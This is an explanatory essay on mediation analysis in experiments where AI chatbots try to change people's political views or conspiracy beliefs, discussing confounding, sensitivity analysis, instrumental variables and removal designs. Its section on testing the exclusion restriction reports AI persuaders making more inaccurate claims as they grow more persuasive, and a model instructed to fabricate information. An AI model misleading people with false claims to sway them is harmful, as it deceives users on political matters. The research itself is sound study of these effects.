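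In *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warned political scientists that dropping participants based on something the treatment could have changed, or adjusting for it, can bias an experiment's results. They found that nearly half of the experimental papers in three leading journals had done one or the other.

If a study excludes participants after random assignment and loses a larger share of one group than of the other, the comparison is probably biased. It can be biased even when the shares are equal, because a dull neutral chat and an annoying persuasive one may drive away different people. Researchers should run attention checks before random assignment and try to get a final rating from everyone they assigned, including those who quit.

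### Ignored interactions and unstable percentages

The product method uses a single b, the mediator's effect on the outcome, for both conditions. *Three Mediation Stories Three Analytic Strategies* (2018) explains why this can fail with the example of families who move to an affluent neighbourhood. Moving may reduce their exposure to violence, but it may also change how much violence affects their mental health.

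When there is such an interaction, the estimate also depends on the sizes of the groups, which it should not. In the earlier rapport example, the estimate was 3 points with equal groups, but it would have been 3.6 if researchers had assigned 80% of the same people to the persuasive conversation. Adding the interaction term removes this dependence, although small experiments estimate interactions very imprecisely.

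The share of an effect that passes through a mediator is also unreliable when the total effect is small or uncertain, because the share is calculated by dividing by that total. Imai and colleagues reanalysed the immigration experiment and estimated that the threatening story raised the probability of wanting less immigration by 0.195, of which 0.105, or 54%, passed through anxiety. But the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 0.067 to 0.324. Dividing 0.105 by the ends of that interval gives shares of 157% and 32%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the 0.105. If the total had been half as large and equally uncertain, its interval would have included zero and the share could have been almost any number, positive or negative.

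Many persuasive effects, including the one in Kalla's eight-week experiment, are small enough for this to happen. That is another reason to report indirect effects in points.

### When the AI adapts to its listener

Peer reviewers raised several of these difficulties with *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 2,306 Americans talked with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The conversations moved preferences by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale.

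To find out what made some conversations more persuasive than others, the researchers had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 code each one for 27 strategies, including evidence, storytelling, rapport, name-calling and stirring up anger. Each strategy scored 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much the AI used it. The AI tended to be more persuasive when it was polite, gave facts and responded to the participant's own concerns.

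*Nature* published the referees' reports and the replies under the paper's submission title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One referee objected that the researchers had not manipulated the AI's strategies: "Simply observing 'the AI used X strategy' is correlational."

The objection is especially serious for an AI because it adapts its strategy to the listener. Suppose half the participants are forthcoming and half are guarded. Forthcoming people explain their worries, so the AI personalizes its case in 80% of their conversations, compared with 20% for guarded people. Forthcoming people move 6 points and guarded people move 2, whether or not the AI personalizes its case. The average movement is then 5.2 points in personalized conversations and 2.8 in the others, so personalization appears to add 2.4 points even though it has no effect.

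The bias can also make a helpful strategy look harmful. An AI rebuts objections most often with people who raise them, and those people are often the hardest to persuade. Lin and colleagues left "address objections" off their list of strategies for this reason, calling it "extremely endogenous", meaning that its use depends on the participant. But several strategies they kept have the same problem to a lesser degree. Empathetic listening, for example, includes acknowledging people's concerns and restating their points, which is easier with people who say more.

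To answer the referee, the researchers ran two new experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which they told the AI not to use a particular strategy. Forbidding facts and evidence made the AI significantly less persuasive in both countries, but forbidding personalization, which they tested only in Poland, made no significant difference. Another referee remarked that the paper's main message had changed from the importance of personalization to the importance of facts.

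So the experimental evidence supported only one of the original correlations. The Polish result does not prove that the American correlation was spurious, because personalization was not strongly correlated with persuasion in Poland or Canada in the first place. Lin and colleagues say personalization may have mattered more in the American election, or the American correlation may not have been causal.

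Two other referees, Nai and Vargiu, asked whether the AI was polite and factual only because its prompt told it to be. In Poland, the researchers therefore tested an AI with no instructions on how to persuade. It used much the same strategies, apart from less storytelling, and the difference in persuasion between this AI and the instructed one was not significant (−1.82 points, 95% confidence interval −6.31 to 2.68). This answers the referees' question well, but it does not show that politeness persuades anyone, because if the AI is polite in nearly every conversation, there are few impolite ones to compare.

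Readers can easily mistake how often the AI used a strategy for how well it worked. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) uses a chart of the AI's most frequent strategies, headed by politeness and evidence, to support the claim that evidence and argument are "the crucial ingredient". The chart shows only what the AI did. The experiments that forbade the AI to use facts, and those in which Hackenburg and colleagues assigned it different strategies, better support Stafford's conclusion about evidence.

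### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

No test can show that sequential ignorability holds, but a sensitivity analysis shows how large a violation would overturn a result. The method Imai and colleagues recommend uses ρ, the correlation between the errors in the rapport and attitude equations, where the errors are the parts of rapport and attitude that the equations don't explain. ρ is 0 if no unmeasured trait affects both, and positive if a trait such as an agreeable temperament raises both.

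The analyst cannot estimate ρ from the data, so she recalculates the indirect effect for a range of possible values. For linear equations without an interaction, the formula is

indirect effect = a × (s_Y / s_M) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))]

where s_Y and s_M are the standard deviations of attitude change and rapport within conditions, and r is the correlation between the two within conditions. In the temperament example, a = 2, s_Y = 5, s_M = √2 and r = 3 / (5√2) = 0.42. The results are:

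| Assumed error correlation ρ | Indirect effect through rapport |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1.8 |

The indirect effect is zero at an error correlation of 0.42, which is the true correlation in this example. An analyst with real data would not know the true correlation and would have to judge whether 0.42 is plausible.

Comparison with other studies is only a weak guide to robustness. The indirect effect in the example is entirely false, yet it vanishes only at 0.42, which looks fairly robust by the standards of other studies. The indirect effect vanished at 0.43 in the immigration experiment, at 0.48 in another well-known framing experiment, and at only about 0.10 in *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes*, a 2026 analysis of where Australian doctors work.

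The correlation of 0.42 can be converted into how strong a single hidden trait would have to be to remove the effect. The share of the leftover variation it explains in rapport, multiplied by the share it explains in attitude change, must equal 0.42 squared, or about 0.18. Temperament in the example explains 50% of one and 36% of the other. A trait that explained 42% of each would also remove the effect.

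Those shares refer only to variation that the measured background does not explain, so they are smaller as shares of the total variation. If prior attitude accounts for 70% of the variation in final attitudes, 36% of the remainder is 11% of the whole. Because of sampling error, an even smaller share can be enough for the confidence interval to include zero. In the immigration experiment, this happened once ρ exceeded 0.34.

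Measured traits provide a more concrete benchmark. *Perceived emotional support mediates the association between childhood family adversity*, a 2025 study of British adolescents, left out each measured confounder in turn and recorded how far the estimate moved. A persuasion researcher could do the same with agreeableness or general trust in AI. If leaving out the strongest of these raises an indirect effect from 3.0 to 3.4, adjusting for one hidden trait of similar strength would lower the effect from 3.0 to about 2.6. This assumes that the hidden trait is no stronger than the measured ones, which is hard to defend if the researchers asked only about age, sex and education.

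Another common measure is the E-value. VanderWeele and Ding, in *Sensitivity analysis in observational research*, defined it as the weakest association, expressed as a risk ratio, that a hidden confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain a result away. Smith and VanderWeele (2019) adapted it to mediation in *Mediational E-values*, where the confounder must be associated with the mediator and the outcome. If RR is the indirect effect as a risk ratio above 1, the formula, which Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, also give, is

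E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose the effect through rapport multiplies the chance of signing a petition by 1.2. The E-value is then 1.2 + √0.24 ≈ 1.69. An unmeasured trait associated with both rapport and signing by risk ratios of about 1.7 each, after adjusting for the measured background variables, could explain the whole indirect effect, but a weaker one could not.

For ratings, researchers can approximate the risk ratio as RR = exp(0.91d), where d is the effect in standard deviations. An indirect effect of 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 gives an E-value of about 1.5. Many indirect effects in persuasion research are no larger than this, so their E-values will usually be low.

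Researchers have not agreed how high an E-value must be to be reassuring. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a study of older German workers, treats values such as 1.92 as relatively high. *Potential Mediators of a School-Based Digital Intervention Targeting Six Lifestyle Risk Behaviours*, a trial with Australian adolescents, reports values mostly between 1.29 and 1.57 and warns that a fairly weak confounder could explain its findings.

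The two measures can also diverge. If the persuasive conversation in the temperament example raised rapport by 0.2 points instead of 2, the estimated indirect effect would fall from 3 to 0.3 and its E-value from about 2.8 to 1.3. The critical error correlation would still be 0.42, because it depends only on how strongly rapport and attitude change are correlated within conditions.

For the same reason, a sensitivity analysis can make a badly biased result look robust. In the example where being convinced created trust, trust and attitude are correlated at 0.71 within conditions, so the false indirect effect wouldn't reach zero until the assumed error correlation reached 0.71. Imai and colleagues state that their method assumes the causal order is right and covers only unmeasured traits that existed before the treatment, so it doesn't cover engagement that the conversation changed.

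### The case for manipulating mediators

Some critics think researchers should largely stop estimating indirect effects this way. In *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?* (2010), Bullock, Green and Ha argued that estimates are probably biased when researchers measure a mediator without manipulating it, and that adding background variables may not remove the bias. They recommended experiments that manipulate the mediator, but warned that a manipulation meant to change one mediator often changes others. It also shows the mediator's effect only in the people whose mediator it changes, who may not resemble everyone else. They concluded that learning about mechanisms takes a long series of experiments.

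Bullock and Green restated the criticism in 2021 in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, complaining that psychologists had largely ignored it for decades. They proposed implicit-mediation analysis, in which researchers add or remove features of a treatment that should affect some mediators and not others. For example, researchers could have an AI present the same facts with and without praise.

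Imai and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They agree that sequential ignorability is a strong assumption that cannot be tested. They also point out that when the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no variables, randomizing only the treatment cannot show even whether the indirect effect is positive or negative without an untestable assumption. But they consider mechanisms "too important to abandon" and want researchers to state the assumption, report a sensitivity analysis and use better designs where they can.

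They also show that manipulating the mediator does not fully solve the problem. Their numerical example, retold here with rapport, divides people into four types:

| Share of people | What the persuasive conversation does to rapport | What rapport does to support for the policy | Effect through rapport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Creates it | Turns support into opposition | −1 |
| 30% | Nothing: they never feel it | Turns opposition into support | 0 |
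| 10% | Destroys it | Turns support into opposition | +1 |
| 30% | Nothing: they always feel it | Turns opposition into support | 0 |

Combining the results of two perfect experiments can give the wrong direction for an effect. Suppose one experiment finds that the conversation raises the share of people who feel rapport by 20 percentage points, and another, which assigns rapport at random, finds that rapport raises support by 20 points. Together, these results suggest that the conversation gains support through rapport. But it could lose 20 points that way if most of the people who warm to the AI are people whose support falls when they feel rapport. This case is contrived, but milder versions are plausible.

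The two sides therefore differ less about the statistics than about whether a fragile estimate is worth reporting. Among studies of AI persuasion, the work of Lin and colleagues supports the critics. Their coded transcripts suggested that both facts and personalization mattered, and they had grounds to treat the two differently only after running new experiments. Such experiments are unusually practical with an AI because a researcher can change its instructions and run the same conversation with thousands of people. Trust and rapport are harder to manipulate. Researchers can encourage a listener to trust the AI but cannot set her level of trust, so to estimate the effect through trust they will often have to measure trust as a mediator and run a sensitivity analysis.

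## Randomizing the AI's persuasion strategy

Researchers can randomly assign each participant to an AI instructed to use evidence, stories, moral appeals or patient listening, then fairly compare how much each group's views change. This avoids the main objection to the coded strategies in the election study by Lin and colleagues. The AI in that study adapted its approach to the listener, so differences between strategies could reflect differences between listeners.

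The comparison shows the total effect of an instruction, through every feature of the conversation that the instruction changes. An AI instructed to tell stories may also cite fewer facts, write longer messages and sound warmer. If the storytelling group moves 2 points less than the evidence group, any of these changes or the stories themselves could be responsible.

### Eight prompts

In the largest experiments of this kind, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned the AI one of eight prompts in each persuasive conversation. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as it could. The table compares the other seven prompts with the basic one, pooling all the studies. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.45 percentage points.

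| Prompt | What the AI had to do | Persuasion compared with the basic prompt (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 |
| Mega | Choose freely among all the other strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate | Mix rhetorical devices from UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar people, agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 |
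| Moral reframing | Tie the policy to the listener's own moral values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 |

The persuasive effect was 10.60 pp with the information prompt and 8.34 pp with the basic one. This 2.26 pp difference is larger than the gain from personalization (0.43 pp) or from a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model (1.59 pp). However, in the first set of conversations, which covered only ten issues and used mostly open-source models, the debate prompt did slightly better than the information prompt.

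Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the results reflect how well these models carried out storytelling and deep canvassing, and do not show that the strategies are weak in general. People may find an AI's empathy less convincing than a person's, and in a conversation of about seven turns, an AI that listens first has less time to argue.

### From prompts to claims

The information prompt also produced the most fact-checkable claims, so the researchers examined whether claim density could explain the differences between prompts. Across the eight prompts, the correlation between average claim density and persuasion was 0.77 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). In the preprint, it was 0.76 (0.05 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion.

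They then extended the analysis to every condition they had randomized, including the model and its training, in two stages:

1. A random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, predicts the number of claims in a conversation from its condition alone. Each prediction comes from a forest fitted to other conversations.
2. A linear regression predicts the participant's final attitude from the predicted number of claims, her initial attitude and the study she was in.

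The researchers compared this regression with one that omits the predicted claims and with one that adds the best available prediction of attitude change for each condition. They found that claims explain 44% of the variation in final attitudes that the conditions can explain at most. Among models whose developers had done the final training themselves, such as GPT-4o, the share was 75%. To illustrate the calculation with invented figures, suppose the regression without claims explains 60.0% of the variation in final attitudes, adding the predicted claims raises this to 61.1%, and adding the best available prediction raises it to 62.5%. The conditions can then explain at most 2.5 percentage points of the variation, and claims explain 1.1 of those, or 44%.

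These percentages describe differences between conditions, so they do not mean that 44% of the AI's persuasion passed through claims. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims. At 0.30 pp each, they would account for 1.7 of the 9.4 pp by which the average condition moved opinion, or 18%. This estimate is also crude, because the first few claims may move opinion more than later ones, and it leaves out arguments that contain nothing to fact-check, such as an appeal to fairness.

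### Prompts as instruments

The two stages closely resemble the method of instrumental variables. Economists use it when they cannot assign the cause that interests them but can find something random that changes it, which they call an instrument. Nobody can assign an AI exactly twelve claims in a free conversation, but a random prompt can push the number up. With a single prompt, the estimate is a simple ratio:

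effect of one claim = effect of the prompt on attitude / effect of the prompt on the number of claims

In the second set of conversations in Study 1, all with GPT-4o, the information prompt added 6.4 claims and 2.65 percentage points (pp) of persuasion compared with the basic prompt, or 0.41 pp per added claim.

This approach solves several problems with the product method. Neither a participant's temperament nor whether she is persuaded can affect which prompt the AI receives, and random errors in counting claims no longer shrink the estimate.

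The method requires the exclusion restriction: the prompt must affect attitudes only by changing the number of claims. Random assignment does not ensure this. If the prompt also affects attitudes in another way, the ratio includes that effect too. Suppose an information prompt adds 10 claims, each of which moves attitudes by 0.1 points, and also makes the AI sound like an expert, which moves them by another 2 points. The total effect is 3 points, and dividing it by 10 claims gives 0.3 points per claim, three times the true value.

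### Testing the exclusion restriction

The information prompt changed the accuracy of claims as well as their number. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it raised the average number of claims from about 9 to 28 but cut the share that were accurate from 78% to 62%. That means accurate claims rose from about 7 to 17, and inaccurate ones from about 2 to 10 or 11. In the same study, accuracy fell from 82% to 72% for GPT-4.5 and from 73% to 45% for xAI's Grok-3.

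Elsewhere in the data, the AI was often less accurate where it was more persuasive. Overall, 81% of its claims were accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 pp lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the AI moved opinion by 15.9 pp and 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% of claims in the average condition.

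False claims could therefore partly explain why the information prompt worked, since invented statistics can be made as striking as needed. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 percentage points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.157). They treat this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause of it.

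It is weak evidence, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The information prompt had changed GPT-4o's accuracy by more than six times as much. A second analysis gave a similar result to the experiment. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the studies. But these conditions may also differ in other ways.

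Length, tone and apparent expertise are harder to rule out. A message with 28 facts is probably longer than one with 9, and its author may seem better informed even if the listener takes in none of them. Even the basic prompt is not a neutral baseline. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of simulated conversations, found that models told to be persuasive relied more on information and dropped techniques that invite the user to reflect.

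Having several prompts makes a partial test possible. If claims were the only route, and every claim were worth the same, each prompt would give the same ratio apart from sampling error. These are the results from Study 3, which used GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3:

| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with the basic prompt (pp) | Points per additional claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.81 | 0.16 |
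| Debate | 12.8 | +1.16 | 0.14 |
| Mega | 12.4 | +1.87 | 0.23 |
| Norms | 12.0 | −0.91 | −0.12 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.80 | −0.31 |
| Basic | 4.3 | – | – |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.47 | 1.76 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.82 | 0.81 |

The ratios differ by far more than chance would explain. Diminishing returns cannot account for this, because the norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt and yet persuaded people less. The norms and debate prompts produced almost the same number of claims, but their effects were 2 percentage points apart. Either the prompts changed something else that affects persuasion, or some kinds of claims are more persuasive than others. A poll result and a fact about a policy's cost each count as one claim, but listeners may care much more about the cost.

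In the earlier GPT-4o conversations, the ratios agree much more closely. The information, debate and mega prompts give 0.41, 0.47 and 0.46, and the other four are compatible with these because their margins of error are wide. This agreement makes the exclusion restriction more plausible for that model but does not prove it. If a feature such as apparent expertise rises in proportion to the number of claims, the ratios will agree but all be too high.

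The reward model clearly fails the test. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict attitude change and used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open-source models, it added 2.32 pp of persuasion but only 1.15 claims, or 2 pp per claim. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the reward model as further evidence that whatever increases claims increases persuasion. Both did increase, but most of the gain in persuasion must have come from something else about the replies it picked, perhaps better claims.

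### Many people, few prompts

The interval from 0.09 to 0.99 is wide for such a large study, mainly because the correlation compares only eight prompts. More participants make the average for each prompt more precise, but they don't increase the number of prompts. Even if every average were exact, a correlation of 0.77 among eight points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.96. The sample is also somewhat smaller than it seems, since the 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people, some of whom took part more than once.

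The interval for the slope is much narrower, from 0.23 to 0.38 pp per claim, probably because the slope model treats the 32 averages (eight prompts in each of four sets of conversations) as independent. The researchers used the same eight prompts in all four sets, so any peculiarity in how a prompt works would probably recur in each set.

A small number of prompts also makes confounding likely. The researchers randomly assigned participants to prompts, but not claim densities to prompts. Deep canvassing, for example, involves few claims and little arguing of any kind. If prompts that produce many claims also tend to produce assertive messages, the experiment cannot separate their effects, however many people take part.

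The pattern does not depend on the information prompt alone, since the correlation in Study 3 is 0.85 across all eight prompts and still 0.77 without that one. There is also some evidence against the rival explanation that the AI persuades more because it sounds more certain. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that claim density predicted persuasion among human persuaders too, and that adjusting for hedges and emphatic words did not reduce the AI's advantage over them. Information probably accounts for much of the persuasive effect, but the 0.30 pp per claim should not be read as the causal effect of adding a claim.

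### An AI as a trained confederate

Psychologists often use a confederate, an actor who follows a script while posing as an ordinary participant. Confederates are expensive, and their behavior varies from one session to the next. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 in this role to test two theories. According to the first, people find a message more persuasive when it fits their traits and beliefs. The second was the elaboration likelihood model. Based on it, they expected conversation to persuade more because it should make people think harder.

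They ran two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, on immigration and on politics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial view in one of four ways:

- a single generic message;
- a single message customized to the participant's background and views;
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it introduced no arguments of its own and helped participants find reasons to change their minds.

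Control participants read or chatted about board games. Most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 pp with no clear differences between methods, although Argyle and colleagues had expected persuasion to increase from the first method to the last. The motivational interview was often the weakest. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 pp, so they could not have detected a benefit from customization as small as the 0.43 pp that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The two results on customization are therefore compatible.

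Argyle and colleagues checked what their instructions had changed by converting the AI's texts into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and plotting them. The full texts formed a separate cluster for each method, but one-sentence summaries of the main argument overlapped across methods. They concluded that the methods differed in presentation but used largely the same arguments.

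The check offers limited reassurance because it could miss a difference in claim density. A one-sentence summary records which position the AI defended and perhaps its main reason, but not how many reasons the AI gave or how good they were. The summaries of the motivational interviews overlapped with the rest even though the AI was instructed not to argue in those interviews, so the check missed that difference.

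Comparing a conversation with the generic message also confounds interaction with customization, because GPT-4 had the participant's background information in both kinds of conversation. Comparing the direct conversation with the customized message is a fairer test of interaction, because the AI had that information in both. The design lacked the fourth combination of interaction and customization, a conversation without the background information.

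The result for elaboration is harder to interpret than the result for customization, because the experiments did not measure how hard participants thought. Perhaps thinking harder does not make people easier to persuade, or perhaps six turns of chat did not make them think any harder than a single message did. In instrumental-variable terms, the numerator of the ratio (the effect of chat on persuasion) is close to zero, and the denominator (the effect of chat on how hard people thought) is unknown.

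Interaction did help in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 percentage points more persuasive than a 200-word message. Argyle and colleagues would probably have detected a difference that large. Their older model, six-turn limit on conversations or different choice of issues could explain the disagreement. Or conversation may help mainly when the AI uses the extra turns to deliver more information.

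### Running a better comparison

Researchers who randomize strategies should publish how each prompt changed the messages, including the number of claims, their accuracy, message length, the number of questions and the amount of praise. These measurements are needed even if the AI followed its instructions, because the exclusion restriction concerns everything else that changed. If several features changed, the second stage can include more than one of them as mediators. Eight prompts allow at most seven mediators, and in practice probably two or three, because the prompts must change them in clearly different proportions.

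Each strategy also needs several prompts. Suppose the true effects of prompts for the same strategy vary with a standard deviation of 1 point because of wording alone. With one prompt per strategy, two equally good strategies would appear to differ by more than a point about half the time, even with unlimited participants. With five prompts per strategy, this would happen about one time in nine. The analysis should treat the prompt as the unit, for example by averaging the results for each prompt before comparing strategies.

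Finally, the strategies should have the same amount of space. The simplest way is to give every AI the same word limit per message and the same number of turns. Adjusting for length afterwards is a poor substitute, because both the prompt and the listener affect length. A common limit does change the question slightly, to which strategy makes the best use of, say, 100 words, since every fact then takes the place of a story or a question. Testing a second limit, such as 300 words, would show whether the ranking depends on the limit.

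## Restricting one route and watching what is lost

If an AI persuades mainly through rapport, it should persuade much less when it can't build any. Researchers test this kind of claim with removal experiments, in which they keep the persuasive conversation, remove one part of it and measure how much of the effect disappears.

### What the loss measures

*Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) illustrates the logic with an experiment on nominees to the US Supreme Court. Some respondents learn a nominee's race and may guess the nominee's party from it. Others learn both, so they don't have to guess. The effect of race in the first group is the total effect, and in the second it is a controlled direct effect. The difference between them, called the eliminated effect, made up most of the total effect.

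This design doesn't need sequential ignorability, because the researchers decide who learns the party. But the eliminated effect combines an indirect effect with an interaction. Suppose respondents assume every nominee is a Republican, whatever the nominee's race, and care less about race when a nominee is a Democrat. Telling them that the nominee is a Democrat would then shrink the effect of race, even though none of that effect had passed through guesses about party.

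For conversations, the full design has four groups: a persuasive and a neutral conversation, each with and without the restriction. If the restriction holds the mediator at m,

eliminated effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, M(0)) − Y(0, m)]

In the earlier rapport example, removing all rapport lowers attitudes by 10 points after the persuasive conversation (from 54 to 44) and by 3 points after the neutral one (from 43 to 40), so the eliminated effect is 7 points. A study that restricted rapport only in the persuasive AI would find a loss of 10 points.

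Claims are easier to handle than rapport. A neutral chat contains no claims about the policy, so there are none to remove and three groups are enough. If the restriction removes every claim, the number of claims is the same as in the neutral chat, and the eliminated effect equals the natural indirect effect even when there are interactions. These simplifications don't apply to trust and rapport, because people feel some of each after any pleasant chat.

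A restriction fixes a mediator only if it sets the mediator to the same known level for everyone and changes nothing else that affects the attitude. The mediator must also have the same effect at that level as it would if it had reached it naturally. Acharya and colleagues note that respondents told a nominee's party may decide that the study is about party and give it more weight than they otherwise would. When a restriction works only partly, the loss still combines an indirect effect and an interaction, but it describes the restriction rather than the mediator. It is then safer to conclude that capping replies at 55 words reduced persuasion by 4 points than that claims accounted for 4 points.

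### Holding an AI to human speed

That example comes from the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered 18,978 conversations. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, wrote 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

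Slowing the AI down was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the sample already collected. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of the sample, its target for the second half is (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words. The restricted AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per reply.

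The restriction reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 pp (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), about 30% of its usual 13.9 pp. The restricted AI performed the same as the strongest human group, debaters who had returned for eight hours of coaching (difference 0.0 pp, −1.7 to 1.6). The debaters were coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, they made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which was not statistically significant.

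The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. Its persuasive effect was 4.2 pp smaller, or 0.17 pp for each of the 25 lost claims. The effect that would remain with no claims depends on how persuasion changes with the number of claims. If every claim adds the same amount, 37 claims account for 6.2 of the 13.9 pp. If every doubling adds the same amount, going from 12 claims to 1 would remove another 9 pp, and claims would account for nearly the whole effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it only reduced the number of claims to about 12.

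The restriction also lowered participants' ratings of the conversation. Ratings of argument strength and of learning each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100, while feeling understood fell by 6.8 and enjoyment by 6.4. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the restriction worked mainly on information. The ratings support that conclusion, but the drops in feeling understood and enjoyment are large enough that some of the 4.2 pp may have been lost through rapport and engagement, unless the lower ratings were a halo effect. The conversations lasted about as long either way (6.4 turns against 6.5), so the loss of persuasion wasn't due to people leaving sooner.

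The restriction may have weakened the AI partly because the minute and a half between short messages gave people time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the unrestricted AI's long, rapid messages gave people less opportunity to do this. Two more conditions, one with long, slow replies and one with short, instant ones, would separate the effect of the delay from the effect of message length.

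### Can claims explain the gap between AI and people?

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). Treating the groups as independent, the 95% confidence interval for R² is wide, from roughly 0.67 to 0.97. The figure is equally high among human persuaders alone, but it comes from only four groups.

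The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the total number of claims (R² = 0.89). Hackenburg and colleagues take this to suggest that the number of claims matters whether or not they are true. The difference is weak evidence for that because there are so few groups.

The researchers also regressed final attitudes on the number of claims and whether the persuader was human. If claims explain the AI's advantage, humans and AIs that make the same number of claims should be equally persuasive. When the data excluded the restricted AI, humans were 0.9 percentage points less persuasive than AIs at the same number of claims (−3.0 to 1.1). When the data included it, they were 1.4 points more persuasive (−0.1 to 3.0). Neither difference is statistically significant, so claims seem to account for most of the gap.

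Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation to the debaters' total, a 54% increase, which implies a total of about 4.6. The restricted AI made about 12 but persuaded no better. If each doubling of claims added 2.6 pp, the rate implied by the AI's own loss, the AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 pp. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or made arguments that contained nothing to fact-check.

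The researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, so the coefficient from this regression may be confounded, as b coefficients often are. For example, a skilled persuader may make more claims and also pick better ones. When the researchers entered claims and words together, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion than words were. This is some evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that longer messages persuade because they are long.

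Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why claims persuade, and each predicts a different result from further removal experiments. If each claim adds a little, removing any relevant claims should reduce persuasion. If persuasion depends on finding the right argument for the listener, a short message with that argument should persuade nearly as well as a long one. If claims serve only as a cue, replacing good claims with an equal number of poor ones should make little difference.

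### Taking the facts out of a debunking conversation

The team behind DebunkBot has since run a set of removal experiments on it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI then had three replies in which to change their mind. The first experiment, with GPT-4 and 1,290 participants, compared the standard conversation with versions that each changed one thing:

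| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief | Difference from standard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 10.9 | – |
| No Facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI had to inform, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Concise | The AI had to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
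| Overt | Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Adversarial | The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |

The differences adjust for initial belief, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the raw falls. Two other versions changed only how the researchers measured belief, and this had no detectable effect.

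Only the No Facts version was clearly less persuasive than the standard conversation. This experiment had no neutral conversation for comparison, but in a second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points after one. If belief would have fallen by the same amount in the first experiment, the standard conversation's real effect was about 9.5 points, and removing facts and reasoning eliminated about three quarters of it. This result agrees with the experiments in Canada and Poland in which Lin and colleagues forbade the AI to use facts.

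As intended, the instruction reduced the AI's specific empirical claims to 0.7 per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and a language model that coded the transcripts found no difference in rapport. But the AI replaced the evidence with more stories and analogies, and 91% of its first messages asked the participant to think about people affected by the events, such as victims of the 9/11 attacks. This may have irritated some believers. The loss of 7.2 points therefore reflects both the missing benefit of evidence and any harm done by what replaced it. Costello and colleagues also caution that the instruction removed facts, sources and precision together.

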